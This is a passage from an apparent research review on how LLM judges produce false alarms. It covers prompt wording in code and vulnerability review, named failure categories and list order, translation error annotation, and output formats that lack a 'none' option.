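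Some of the rejections may also have been right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, ran the same programs against stronger tests and found that 17 of the 164 supposedly correct HumanEval programs failed. The MBPP labels were even less reliable, because the code meant to check the programs never ran its tests. The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so one mislabelled program can count against a judge several times. Seventeen faulty programs are too few to explain GPT-4o's 77 extra rejections on HumanEval, but they mean the published false alarm rates are somewhat too high.

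### Newer models and better labels

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with almost the same prompts and six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag dropped programs whose labels disagreed with the stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks.

On these audited programs, the false alarm rate was 10.6% when the models were asked for only a verdict, 14.0% when they were also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when they were asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Asking for all three instead of only a verdict added 5.4 percentage points when comparing each model's verdicts on the same programs (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). All six models raised more false alarms when asked for all three, though the increase for GPT-6 Luna was barely distinguishable from zero. The share of buggy programs that the models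 accepted went from 1.0% to 0.8%.

The effect is much smaller than in the original study. Under the original scoring, the new models' false alarms rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, while the average for the original five models rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. The relative increases are similar, at 37% and 45%. The models, their settings and how Farrag accessed them all changed between the studies, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better models. Within a model family, stronger models shifted less. The longest prompt added 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Haiku, and 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, compared with 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

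These results can't show whether only the threshold moved. The models already caught 99.0% of the buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt. If discrimination had stayed the same, lowering the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 10.6% to 16.0% would have raised the hit rate to only about 99.5%. The observed rate was 99.2%, and the difference is within the margin of error. A test with subtler faults would be more informative because the models would miss more of them.

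Farrag then looked for real defects in the supposedly correct programs that judges had rejected, using counterexamples from the judges and from the written requirements. Many of these programs had passed the audit but failed on valid inputs. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rate was 3.7% when judges gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. This 2.2-point increase is less than half the increase measured with the audited labels.

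### Changing only the wording

The longer prompts in these studies both hint that something may be wrong and ask for more output. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of the task but always asked for the same output: a yes-or-no verdict, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words. Eight models judged 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a known security vulnerability and 435 harmless counterparts.

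A neutral prompt asked the model to review the code "to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable". A second asked it to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and a third to identify potential violations of those guidelines. The table averages the results over the eight models.

| Task wording | Vulnerable code flagged | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verify compliance | 65% | 66% |
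| Neutral | 69% | 65% |
| Identify potential violations | 85% | 85% |

Asking models to find violations raised the hit rate by 16 points and the false alarm rate by 20, compared with the neutral prompt. Asking them to verify compliance changed little on average. Every model flagged more harmless code when asked to find violations than when asked to verify compliance. The difference ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 for Qwen3 Coder Next.

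The models could hardly tell the two kinds of code apart under any of the wordings. When discrimination is that poor, a change in willingness to flag code changes hits and false alarms by similar amounts. The experiment is good evidence that wording shifts the threshold, but it can't show whether wording would also affect discrimination in a judge that could tell the two kinds apart. The two guideline prompts also set slightly different tasks, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. Code can contain a "potential violation" of a guideline without being vulnerable, so some models may have applied a broader standard when asked for violations.

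Another pair of prompts avoids this problem by keeping the neutral question and putting a sentence about consequences in front of it. A warning that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach barely changed the rate of hits or false alarms. A sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code, which mentioned delays from false alarms, lowered both rates by about 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of missing something, so the warning added little. If so, even a neutrally worded request to check for vulnerabilities pushes models somewhat towards reporting them.

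Prompt wording can also make fault reports nearly disappear. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), models looked for code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. Changing only the wording of the prompt changed between 40% and 72% of their decisions. When told that the code had already passed an automatic check, the models reported almost no smells. How often a judge reports faults under a single prompt is therefore a weak guide to how many faults there are.

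### Expectation, commitment or search

Asking a judge for faults could produce false alarms in at least three ways. The request may imply that a fault is likely, so the judge needs less evidence to report one (expectation). If the judge must also supply an explanation or a fix, it may lean towards a verdict that gives it something to explain or fix (commitment). Or the judge may examine the work more closely and misread some of what it finds (search). More than one of these could happen at once.

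Expectation is the explanation with the most direct support. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the wording changed the verdicts even though the models had to produce the same kind of output each time, so neither a longer explanation nor a fix can account for the difference. The invented faults also fit this explanation. When a note about the code's author changed GPT-5.2's verdict on nine vulnerable pieces of code from safe to vulnerable, the model identified the real vulnerability in only two. The vulnerability it named was clearly wrong in five and partly right in the other two. Nine cases are a small sample, and the note was not a request to find faults, but these cases show that a verdict can change without the model understanding the code any better.

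Jin and Chen's longest prompt contains a stronger cue to find faults than the wording of its question. Two of its three steps apply only if the judge finds a fault, which could suggest that finding one is the normal outcome. But that can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because the prompt that asked for an explanation whatever the verdict accounts for 53 of the 77 extra rejections. Mistral's false alarms, by contrast, fell with that prompt and rose only with the one that added the conditional steps.

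The effect of commitment is harder to assess. Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first, and GPT-4o writes its answer in order, so writing the explanation and corrected code can't have influenced the verdict, although the request for them might have. Models that reason before answering could draft a complaint first and then choose a verdict to match. None of these studies tested that possibility separately.

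The evidence is mixed on whether judges check code more carefully when asked to find faults. The explanations in Jin and Chen's study show little sign of careful checking, since nearly half made only broad claims about logic. But Farrag's corrected labels suggest that newer models found more real defects. On the audited programs, when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, 158 verdicts on supposedly correct code changed from acceptance to rejection and 22 changed the other way, a net rise of 136 rejections. With the corrected labels, the net rise in rejections of correct code was about 46. So about two-thirds of the extra rejections were of defective programs, or about two-fifths if defects that appear only at numeric limits, such as very large integers, don't count. These shares are somewhat inflated because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs. Still, at least one judge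 had named the defect in 29 of the 39 programs that the systematic check of rejected code newly confirmed as defective.

An earlier study suggests that closer examination does not necessarily produce false alarms. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested prompts that asked for more analysis but no fix. One told the judge to summarise the requirement, describe what the code does and then compare the two point by point. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval was 15% with this prompt, compared with 48% when it was asked only for a verdict and 89% when it was also asked for an explanation and a fix. The study used only correct programs, though, so the comparison prompt may have made GPT-4o more likely to accept any program, correct or not.

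Another prompt in that study told the judge to list the requirement's obligations and mark each one as satisfied or not. This is close to having the judge write its own checklist, but the list covers what the code should do instead of how it could fail. GPT-4o's false alarms fell to 28% on HumanEval but rose from 36% to 52% on MBPP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not show the same rise on MBPP. The label errors that Farrag later found in MBPP may have affected the result, since a judge that checks each obligation is more likely to notice when a program labelled correct is actually wrong.

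Experiments could separate the three accounts more cleanly:

- To test expectation, keep a verdict-only answer and change what the prompt implies about how common faults are. If false alarms rise, the cue is enough on its own.
- To test commitment, ask for the verdict in one call and for the explanation and fix in a later one, mentioning them in advance to only half of the judges. If only the judges that know what is coming raise more false alarms, the prospect of having to explain or repair a fault is responsible. Requiring an equally long justification for a favourable verdict would show whether the one-sided request matters.
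- To test search, use programs with subtle but confirmed defects alongside others that have survived thorough checking. If the longer prompt mainly increases rejections of the defective ones, the judge is finding more, and if it increases both by similar amounts on the z scale, the threshold has moved.

Farrag notes that a two-step procedure, in which the judge is asked for a diagnosis only after it rejects a program, remains untested. Testing it would take relatively little compute, because only rejected programs need a second call.

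## How named categories steer what a judge reports

The wording of a request can change how readily a judge reports faults. A failure checklist also names the faults, and the names may affect which ones the judge reports and lead it to report some that aren't there.

### Priming and anchoring

A named category could affect a judge in two ways, which psychologists call priming and anchoring. Priming means that meeting one idea makes related ideas come to mind more easily. A judge that has just read "skipped check" may pick out details that resemble a skipped check, or read an ambiguous detail as one. Anchoring means that a judgment stays too close to its starting point. An anchored judge starts from the possibility that the agent skipped a check, and doesn't move far enough from it when the record contains evidence against it. For an AI model, both terms describe only patterns in the output,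 not what happens inside the model.

| | Priming predicts | Anchoring predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean items most at risk | Those with a detail that resembles a listed fault | Those that don't clearly rule out a listed fault |
| Moving an item to the top of the list | Little or no effect | More reports of that item |
| Real faults | The judge finds more of the listed types | The judge may give a real fault the name it started from |

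Priming could lead a judge to report a fault in the clean kettle record because the agent never asked for a photograph, which looks a little like a skipped check. Anchoring would be the greater risk if the record didn't show whether the eligibility check had run.

Under both accounts, a judge should report a type of fault more often when the list names it. A researcher could test this by running one judge on the same clean records with two lists, one naming skipped checks and the other unsupported promises, to see whether each list produces more false alarms of the type it names. Reversing the order of a longer list would test for anchoring. Neither account determines whether the total number of false alarms would rise, since a judge could report more skipped checks while making fewer vague complaints. The published evidence is less direct, and much of it concerns how judges label real failures.

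### One named failure in 2,316 records

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied how language models go wrong on maths problems and looked closely at one category, "Compositional Collapse", in which the model notices a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted 22 school-level word problems in nine languages each, with eleven languages in all. This gave 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were failures. The problems are variations on only eight basic ones, so the records are less varied than their number suggests.

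The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the problem, the correct answer and the model's work. It decided whether the model's answer was right. Then, for each of three named categories of failure, it either quoted evidence from the work or wrote "none". Besides Compositional Collapse, the categories were Reasoning Drift (the early steps are right, but a later one introduces an error that spreads) and Format Instability (the work breaks a required format). A simple program then checked the categories in a fixed order and labeled each failure with the first one that had evidence. Failures without evidence for any category went into a leftover group.

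When the program checked Collapse first, Collapse was the most common failure for all twelve models. But the judge had quoted evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the failures, almost always Collapse and Drift together. The definitions make this likely, because a model that drops part of a problem late in its work has also made a late error that spreads. When Beesetty had the program check Drift first, Drift became the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

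The range is that wide because the categories overlap. Collapse gets 76.4% of failures when the program checks it first, since it takes every failure with any evidence for it, but only 26.4% when the program checks it last, since it keeps only the failures with no evidence for another named category. The reordering took place after the judge had finished, so this result is no evidence of anchoring in the judge. It does show that a table giving each failure one label can depend heavily on the rule for breaking ties.

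### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

One native speaker for each language reviewed a sample of 179 records. They agreed with the judge on whether the answer was correct in 97.8% of cases. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

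Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.932 for correctness.

The reviewers considered 142 of the answers wrong. For each, they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They had a short definition and an example, but didn't see the category's name or the judge's verdict.

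| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 records, or 50.7%. By chance, both would say "Collapse" for 24.2% of records (94/142 × 52/142) and "not Collapse" for 21.4% (48/142 × 90/142), for a total of 45.7%. So κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.093, which means agreement was barely better than chance. The total and κ were calculated from unrounded figures.

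A kappa that low could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Beesetty checked this by asking a different native speaker of each language to rate the same 142 records. These reviewers answered "Unclear" for 21 of them. On the other 121, the two rounds of reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, while neither round agreed with the judge at more than 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, at least when given the same definition and example.

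### The same judge with the reviewers' instructions

Beesetty then reran Claude Sonnet 5 on the 142 records with the instructions written for the human reviewers. On the 106 records where the judge and both rounds of reviewers gave a definite answer, the judge's kappa with the second round rose from 0.147 with the original prompt to 0.636. The judge now reported Collapse in 44.3% of cases, close to the reviewers' 40.5% to 42.1%. The model could evidently apply the category much as people did, and the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement.

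Beesetty lists four differences between the prompts:

- **Definition:** the original prompt counted parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' instructions counted only parts it had noticed.
- **Task:** the original prompt told the judge to look for every listed failure in every record. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about answers they considered wrong.
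- **Example:** only the reviewers' instructions included one.
- **Correct answer:** both the judge and the reviewers had it, but only the original prompt told its reader to assess the work against it.

The reviewers' instructions also left out the name "Compositional Collapse" and allowed the answer "Unclear", which the judge gave for 26 records. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show that the name, the search for every listed failure or any other single feature caused the extra reports. The original prompt's broader definition could explain some of them without any steering, and those reports would be correct under that definition. The shared example may also have raised agreement between the judge and the reviewers by giving both the same narrow idea of a typical case.

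Results from other judges suggest that the original prompt did not affect every judge the same way. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the reviewers about as poorly as Claude had, while Qwen2.5-32B reported Collapse in only 13.2% of the 121 records, far less often than the reviewers did. Naming the category may have raised Qwen's count, but it did not make every judge over-report.

### A false alarm or a wrong name

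In most of these disagreements, the answer had really failed, and the dispute was over what to call the failure. The judge, Claude, reported Collapse 94 times in the sample. The first reviewers accepted 38 of those reports (40%), though they had marked all 94 answers wrong. Claude was almost always right that something had failed, but it agreed with people about which failure it was less than half the time.

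A false alarm on a clean item makes someone look for a fault that doesn't exist, while a wrong name for a real failure gives them a poor idea of its cause. Wrong names also distort comparisons between systems, even if the total number of failures is correct.

This study gives no sign that the named failures made the judge reject correct answers. The judge and the reviewers disagreed about correctness in only four cases, and Beesetty traced all four to text that had been cut short. But the judge was given the correct answer, which made correctness easy to assess. A misleading list could much more easily sway a judge that has no answer to compare against, such as one deciding whether a refund was handled properly.

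A faulty translation did produce reports that look more like false alarms. One problem asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. The English version says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies count, and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". As translated, the problem gives only 99 spotted puppies out of 900, or 11%, which is what the models working in Bengali generally answered. Measured against the official answer of 89%, these models seemed to have identified Ibrahim's puppies and then left them out of the spotted total.

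The judge reported Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese records for this problem and its variant, while the first reviewers reported it in four and the second reviewers in eight. One of the second reviewers explained, unprompted, that the model had left the puppies out because the text didn't mention spots.

These records inflated the judge's apparent over-reporting. Across the whole sample, it reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers (94 reports against 52). Without the round of questions that contained the puppy problems, the factor is 1.17 (48 against 41). Removing only the 32 records affected by the translation error gives a factor of 1.40 (67 against 48), so that error isn't the only reason for the gap. Of the other 25 records in that round, 21 are in Telugu, the only language that Beesetty reviewed personally in the first round. That is too little evidence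 to decide whether the judge or the reviewer was at fault.

Outside that round, the judge and the reviewers reported Collapse at similar rates but often disagreed about where it occurred (kappa 0.180). A judge can therefore produce a believable total for a category while assigning it to the wrong records.

### Can the rubric alone predict the verdict?

If names and wording steer a judge, some of its verdicts should be predictable without seeing the work. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using medical conversations from HealthBench. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether responses from four models met criteria written by doctors. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone.

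The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, was between 0.80 and 0.88; guessing would score 0.50. Criteria that the judge marked "not met" were longer on average and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

This is weaker evidence of steering than it may seem, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A response is more likely to advise seeing a doctor than to give the exact dose of a particular drug, so a classifier could also predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts. The link with the word "fail" is also hard to interpret, because some HealthBench criteria describe bad behaviour. If a criterion reads "fails to mention a risk", a verdict of "not met" means the response did mention it.

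Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, another model wrote a pair of responses for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge got both responses right in 186 of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 219, and got both wrong in 88. It rejected 60% of the responses that violated the criterion and 41% of those that met it. If each rejection counts as a reported fault, these rates give a d′ of about 0.5, which means the judge was poor at telling good responses from bad ones, and a c of almost exactly 0, which means it had no overall lean towards reporting faults.

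In the other test, the researchers kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did for only 17% of Gemma's responses and 32% of Llama's. The judge marked 82% of Gemma's responses and 65% of Llama's as meeting neither the original criterion nor its reverse, and it rarely marked a response as meeting both.

That looks like a strong tendency to find fault whatever the criterion says, though some of those verdicts may be correct. A response that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion requiring it to recommend the drug and one requiring it to advise against the drug. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that a criterion's wording causes the verdict.

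### The order of the list

Beesetty's reordering took place outside the judge. A researcher has to change the order of the list in the prompt to test whether that order anchors the judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this with six open models, which scored stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, always on a five-point scale. Each criterion appeared equally often in every position.

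The position of a criterion had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests. The average score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap, 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries, could easily move an item across a pass mark.

The order of the criteria matters, but these results don't show that judges anchor on the first item. Xu and colleagues report the size of the gaps, but not whether earlier criteria receive harsher scores. A judge's earlier scores could also influence its later ones, which would produce an order effect even if the first item had no special influence.

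In a related experiment, the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the five possible scores, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 12% of the time and the last 31%. Simple anchoring on the first item would therefore not explain both results. A judge that has to pick one fault type from a list faces a similar choice, so the fault it reports most often may partly reflect where that fault appears in the list.

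### When one fault colours the rest

A judge's view of one criterion can also affect its other scores, so that it scores every criterion similarly even when the work is weaker on some of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this criteria entanglement in *Curse of Knowledge*, and it is also known as the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had its language models assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid this effect.

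Li and colleagues had an AI model revise creative writing to exploit either entanglement or gaps in the rubric, while trying to preserve the meaning. They counted how often a judge's score rose by at least half a point.

| Judge | Unaltered text | Text exploiting entanglement | Text exploiting gaps in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 27% |
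| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 18% |

In these tests, entanglement made judges too generous. On a failure checklist, it could also make them too harsh. If the kettle agent really had promised a lid that nobody ordered, a judge might also wrongly report an invented detail and a skipped check. These false alarms would appear only in faulty records, so a test on clean records would miss them.

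It isn't clear that AI judges show a stronger halo effect than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, halo correlations for individual AI judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Those for human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the measure on people alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters when they calibrated it on people and AI judges together. Comparisons between studies that calibrate differently are therefore unreliable.

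Assessing criteria separately doesn't remove every error. Li and colleagues also used role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct problems. When judges assessed all the criteria together, the number of problems they reported levelled off at about 15. When they assessed one dimension at a time, the number no longer levelled off, but they still reported one or two problems in dialogues that had none.

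### The categories that judges use in translation

Translation offers a good test of how judges use named categories because professional translators have long marked errors with a shared list, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). It includes types such as mistranslation, omission and punctuation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professionals on German and English translations from a public test set. The models worked from the instructions used for the human annotations.

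The table's F1 scores measure how closely annotators agreed on where each type of error occurred. A score of 1 would mean that two annotators marked overlapping passages with the same label every time.

| Error type | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
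| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0 |
| Error in the original text | 0.11 | 0 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslation but fell far short on punctuation, and they never matched people on untranslated text or errors in the original. A second set of translations, covering 70 language pairs, showed a similar contrast between mistranslation and punctuation. The instructions named all these types, so naming an error type is evidently not enough to make a judge find the errors that people find. The scores don't show whether the models reported too few punctuation errors, too many or different ones. The professionals often disagreed with one another, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable judgments.

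For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had professionals mark errors in 225 translated test questions, 25 in each of nine languages. In a small manual check, they found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large sometimes labelled answer options "Mistranslation" even though the translations were plausible. GPT-5.2 did this less often. The label may have primed the judges to mistake wrong options for translation errors, since most options in a multiple-choice question are deliberately wrong. But they didn't test a prompt without the label, so the check can't show that the label was the cause.

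Some judges also blamed the translation for oddities in the original. One English question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. About 14% of the errors that Mistral Large marked, and 13% of those that Llama 4 marked, overlapped with such oddities, compared with 8% for the professionals and 6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had itself identified the oddities, which may have made its own figure too low. As with Beesetty's puppies, the fault was real, but the list covered only faults in the work under review.

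A judge that reports more errors than a human may be reporting real ones that the human left unmarked. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) found that GPT-4o reported 3.3 errors per passage where people had reported 1.6. The prompt asked for "up to 5 errors", which may have raised the count. But when the researchers read a sample of the models' reports, they judged that few were invented and that many were subtle errors the human annotators had left unmarked. For instance, GPT-4o flagged "The battery is working" as a translation of a Chinese sentence meaning that the battery is in use. The models were less reliable at classifying errors, and most often confused style with fluency.

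### Faults the list leaves out

A list can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't name. Chen, Han and colleagues argue in their survey that telling judges what to attend to also permits them to ignore everything else. People make a similar mistake when branches are missing from a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a breakdown.

Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4o a prompt listing broad error types such as accuracy, style and fluency. It reported no omissions, although an omission counts as an accuracy error. It began to find them after the researchers added an example of an omission, another example and fuller explanations of each type. The total number of errors it reported fell from 3.3 to 2.7 per passage, so naming one more type of fault did not simply add flags. But the new prompt also changed how the model graded severity, which may have affected the total. Examples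 can also narrow what a judge reports. In *JuICE*, examples limited to surface errors made the judge miss more of the subtler ones.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the drawback is real but depends on how the judge scores the work. In creative writing, where the rubric asked for an overall impression on each criterion, text that exploited gaps in the rubric raised scores more often than unaltered text for all five judges. In role-play, where judges deducted points for specific faults, such text made almost no difference to the three general models but raised scores roughly twice as often for the two reasoning models.

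Those tests had no condition without a rubric, so we can't tell from them whether the rubric caused the oversight. The same researchers also ran a test that compared judges with and without a rubric. When judges compared two responses after an AI model had rewritten the weaker one to suit the rubric, having the rubric lowered their accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. On ordinary pairs, the rubric changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 points.

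How much a list misses also depends on how complete it is. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested a list of eight types of reasoning error in AI-written security analyses. To avoid steering the judges, the researchers first asked three of them to describe any errors without seeing the list. The judges produced 324 different labels, and 313 of these fitted one of the eight types. A list this broad leaves little out, but broad types can fit almost any label, and the count excludes any faults that all three judges missed. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a rubric omits a requirement, a program loses no points for breaking it, however accurately the judge applies the rest.

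A judge can also report a false fault under a listed category because it applied a requirement that isn't on the list. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes cases in which judges added their own requirements. One criterion concerned a filter for matches with public code. The response described the filter, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as violated because the response hadn't explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard. In another case, a judge rewarded a response for being in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric said otherwise.

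## When "no fault" is hard to answer

A judge can also raise a false alarm, even after reading the record correctly, because its output format has no option for "no fault."

### Formats that force a report

In the clean kettle record, the agent made every required check and refunded the right amount. If the prompt ends with "Name the agent's main failure and the step where it happened", and the output has a required field for one of the six failure types, no permitted answer is correct. The judge has to pick the closest type, perhaps a skipped check, since the agent never asked for a photograph. Other formats make it easier to report no fault.

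| Output format | Possible answers for the clean kettle record |
|---|---|
| Main failure, one of six types required | A false alarm |
| List of failures, at least one entry required | One or more false alarms |
| One of six types required, but the instructions permit "none" | A false alarm, or an answer that breaks the format |
| One of six types or "none" | "None" or a false alarm |
| Verdict first, then a type only if the verdict is "faulty" | "Correct" or a false alarm |

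If software enforces either of the first two formats, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, however capable the judge is. If the agent mishandles one request in 1,000, the shop would get 100,000 reports from 100,000 records, and only 100 would be about runs where the agent had done something wrong. These formats suit only runs already known to have failed.

The last two formats both allow a correct answer, but they may not work equally well. "None" is one of seven answers in the list, while "correct" is one of two in the verdict. A judge that was unsure about a clean record and guessed at random would pass it one time in seven with the list and half the time with the verdict.

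One published tool comes close to the forced format. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step from which a failed agent could no longer recover and assigns it to one of nine failure categories. The judge's checklist has a tenth entry, "Inconclusive (use sparingly)", for runs that don't clearly fit the other nine, but a judge that chooses it must still write a label describing the type of failure. Elsewhere, the paper describes "inconclusive" more loosely, as an answer for when the judge can't identify a well-supported critical failure. Neither version lets the judge report that the run went well. No such option was necessary for the benchmark, because all 170 runs had failed, but a developer who used the checklist on ordinary traffic would need to add one.

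A judge that must choose a category can put cases it can't place into a broad one. On 39 failed runs from a simulated shop, the judge with only the checklist used "Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure" as a catch-all. A third of those runs had failed because the agent lacked information from the user, and the judge labelled none of them correctly. A judge might also use the same broad category for false alarms on clean runs, but this benchmark has no clean runs to test this.

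### When the right answer is missing

One way researchers study forced answers is to remove the correct option from a multiple-choice exam question and see whether a model rejects the options that remain. Choosing one of them is roughly like reporting a fault in clean work.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 maths questions that originally had ten options each. The prompt told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Nine models still chose an invalid option, at rates from 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano). The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

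A model that doesn't know the right answer might not notice when it is missing from the options. Kim and Jung therefore looked separately at the questions that each model had always answered correctly when the right option was there. With that option missing, the models still chose an invalid one for 8.6% to 45.5% of these questions, so lack of knowledge explains only a small part of the problem.

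The prompt also stated a scoring rule: four points for a correct answer, minus one for an invalid one and zero for abstaining. If a model thinks an option has a chance q of being right, choosing it earns 4q − (1 − q) points on average. That beats abstaining when q is above 20%. With a penalty of x points, the break-even chance is

q = x / (4 + x)

It is 11% for a penalty of half a point and 33% for two points. A model that weighed the penalty should have abstained more as the penalty grew, unless it was almost always very sure either way. But the penalty made little difference. On the questions it had reliably solved, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 13.1% of the time with the smallest penalty and 13.2% with the largest.

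The wording of the instruction mattered more. On questions it reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 32.5% when the prompt also included an instruction about uncertainty. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt said there might be no valid option. All six models compared did best with this last prompt. The equivalent for a judge would be to tell it that the work may contain no faults, rather than to tell it to report only faults it is sure of.

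The problem may be worse outside maths. On 340 questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% on the maths questions. The comparison is loose because the two sets also differ in the number of options. However, Tam, Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in an earlier study of 28 models, *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025). When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", accuracy fell by roughly 30% to 50%, but the fall was much smaller in maths than in subjects such as business ethics.

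Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem and see that it isn't listed, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against one another. Judges face both kinds of task. A judge can compare the kettle refund with the price of the order, but it can't calculate whether an apology was warm enough.

### A printed "none" or permission in the instructions

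A prompt can list "none" among the answers or merely mention in the instructions that the judge may give it. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, compared the two using questions about long passages. They arranged the questions in 300 groups of five and deleted the correct answers to two questions in each group. Eleven models then worked on the same questions in three formats:

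- Pooled: the model matches all five questions to a single list of their remaining options, and the instructions permit "none".
- Separate, with an instruction: each question has its own options, and the instructions permit "none".
- Separate, with a printed option: each question has its own options, one of which is "none of these".

The first three columns of figures show how often models answered a question whose answer was missing. The last two show how often they declined to answer a question whose answer was present.

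| Model | Answered wrongly: pooled | Answered wrongly: instruction | Answered wrongly: printed "none" | Declined wrongly: pooled | Declined wrongly: printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 49.7% | 33.7% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
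| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 76.3% | 57.3% | 38.5% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The two formats with separate questions give the cleanest comparison. Printing "none" reduced wrong answers for every model. The three Gemini models, which already used the permission most, improved by 2 to 6 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B, which had hardly used it, improved by 52. By contrast, rewording the permission in the pooled format changed the rate by less than 3 points for the five models that Eltahir and colleagues tested. Both wordings already indicated that an answer might be missing.

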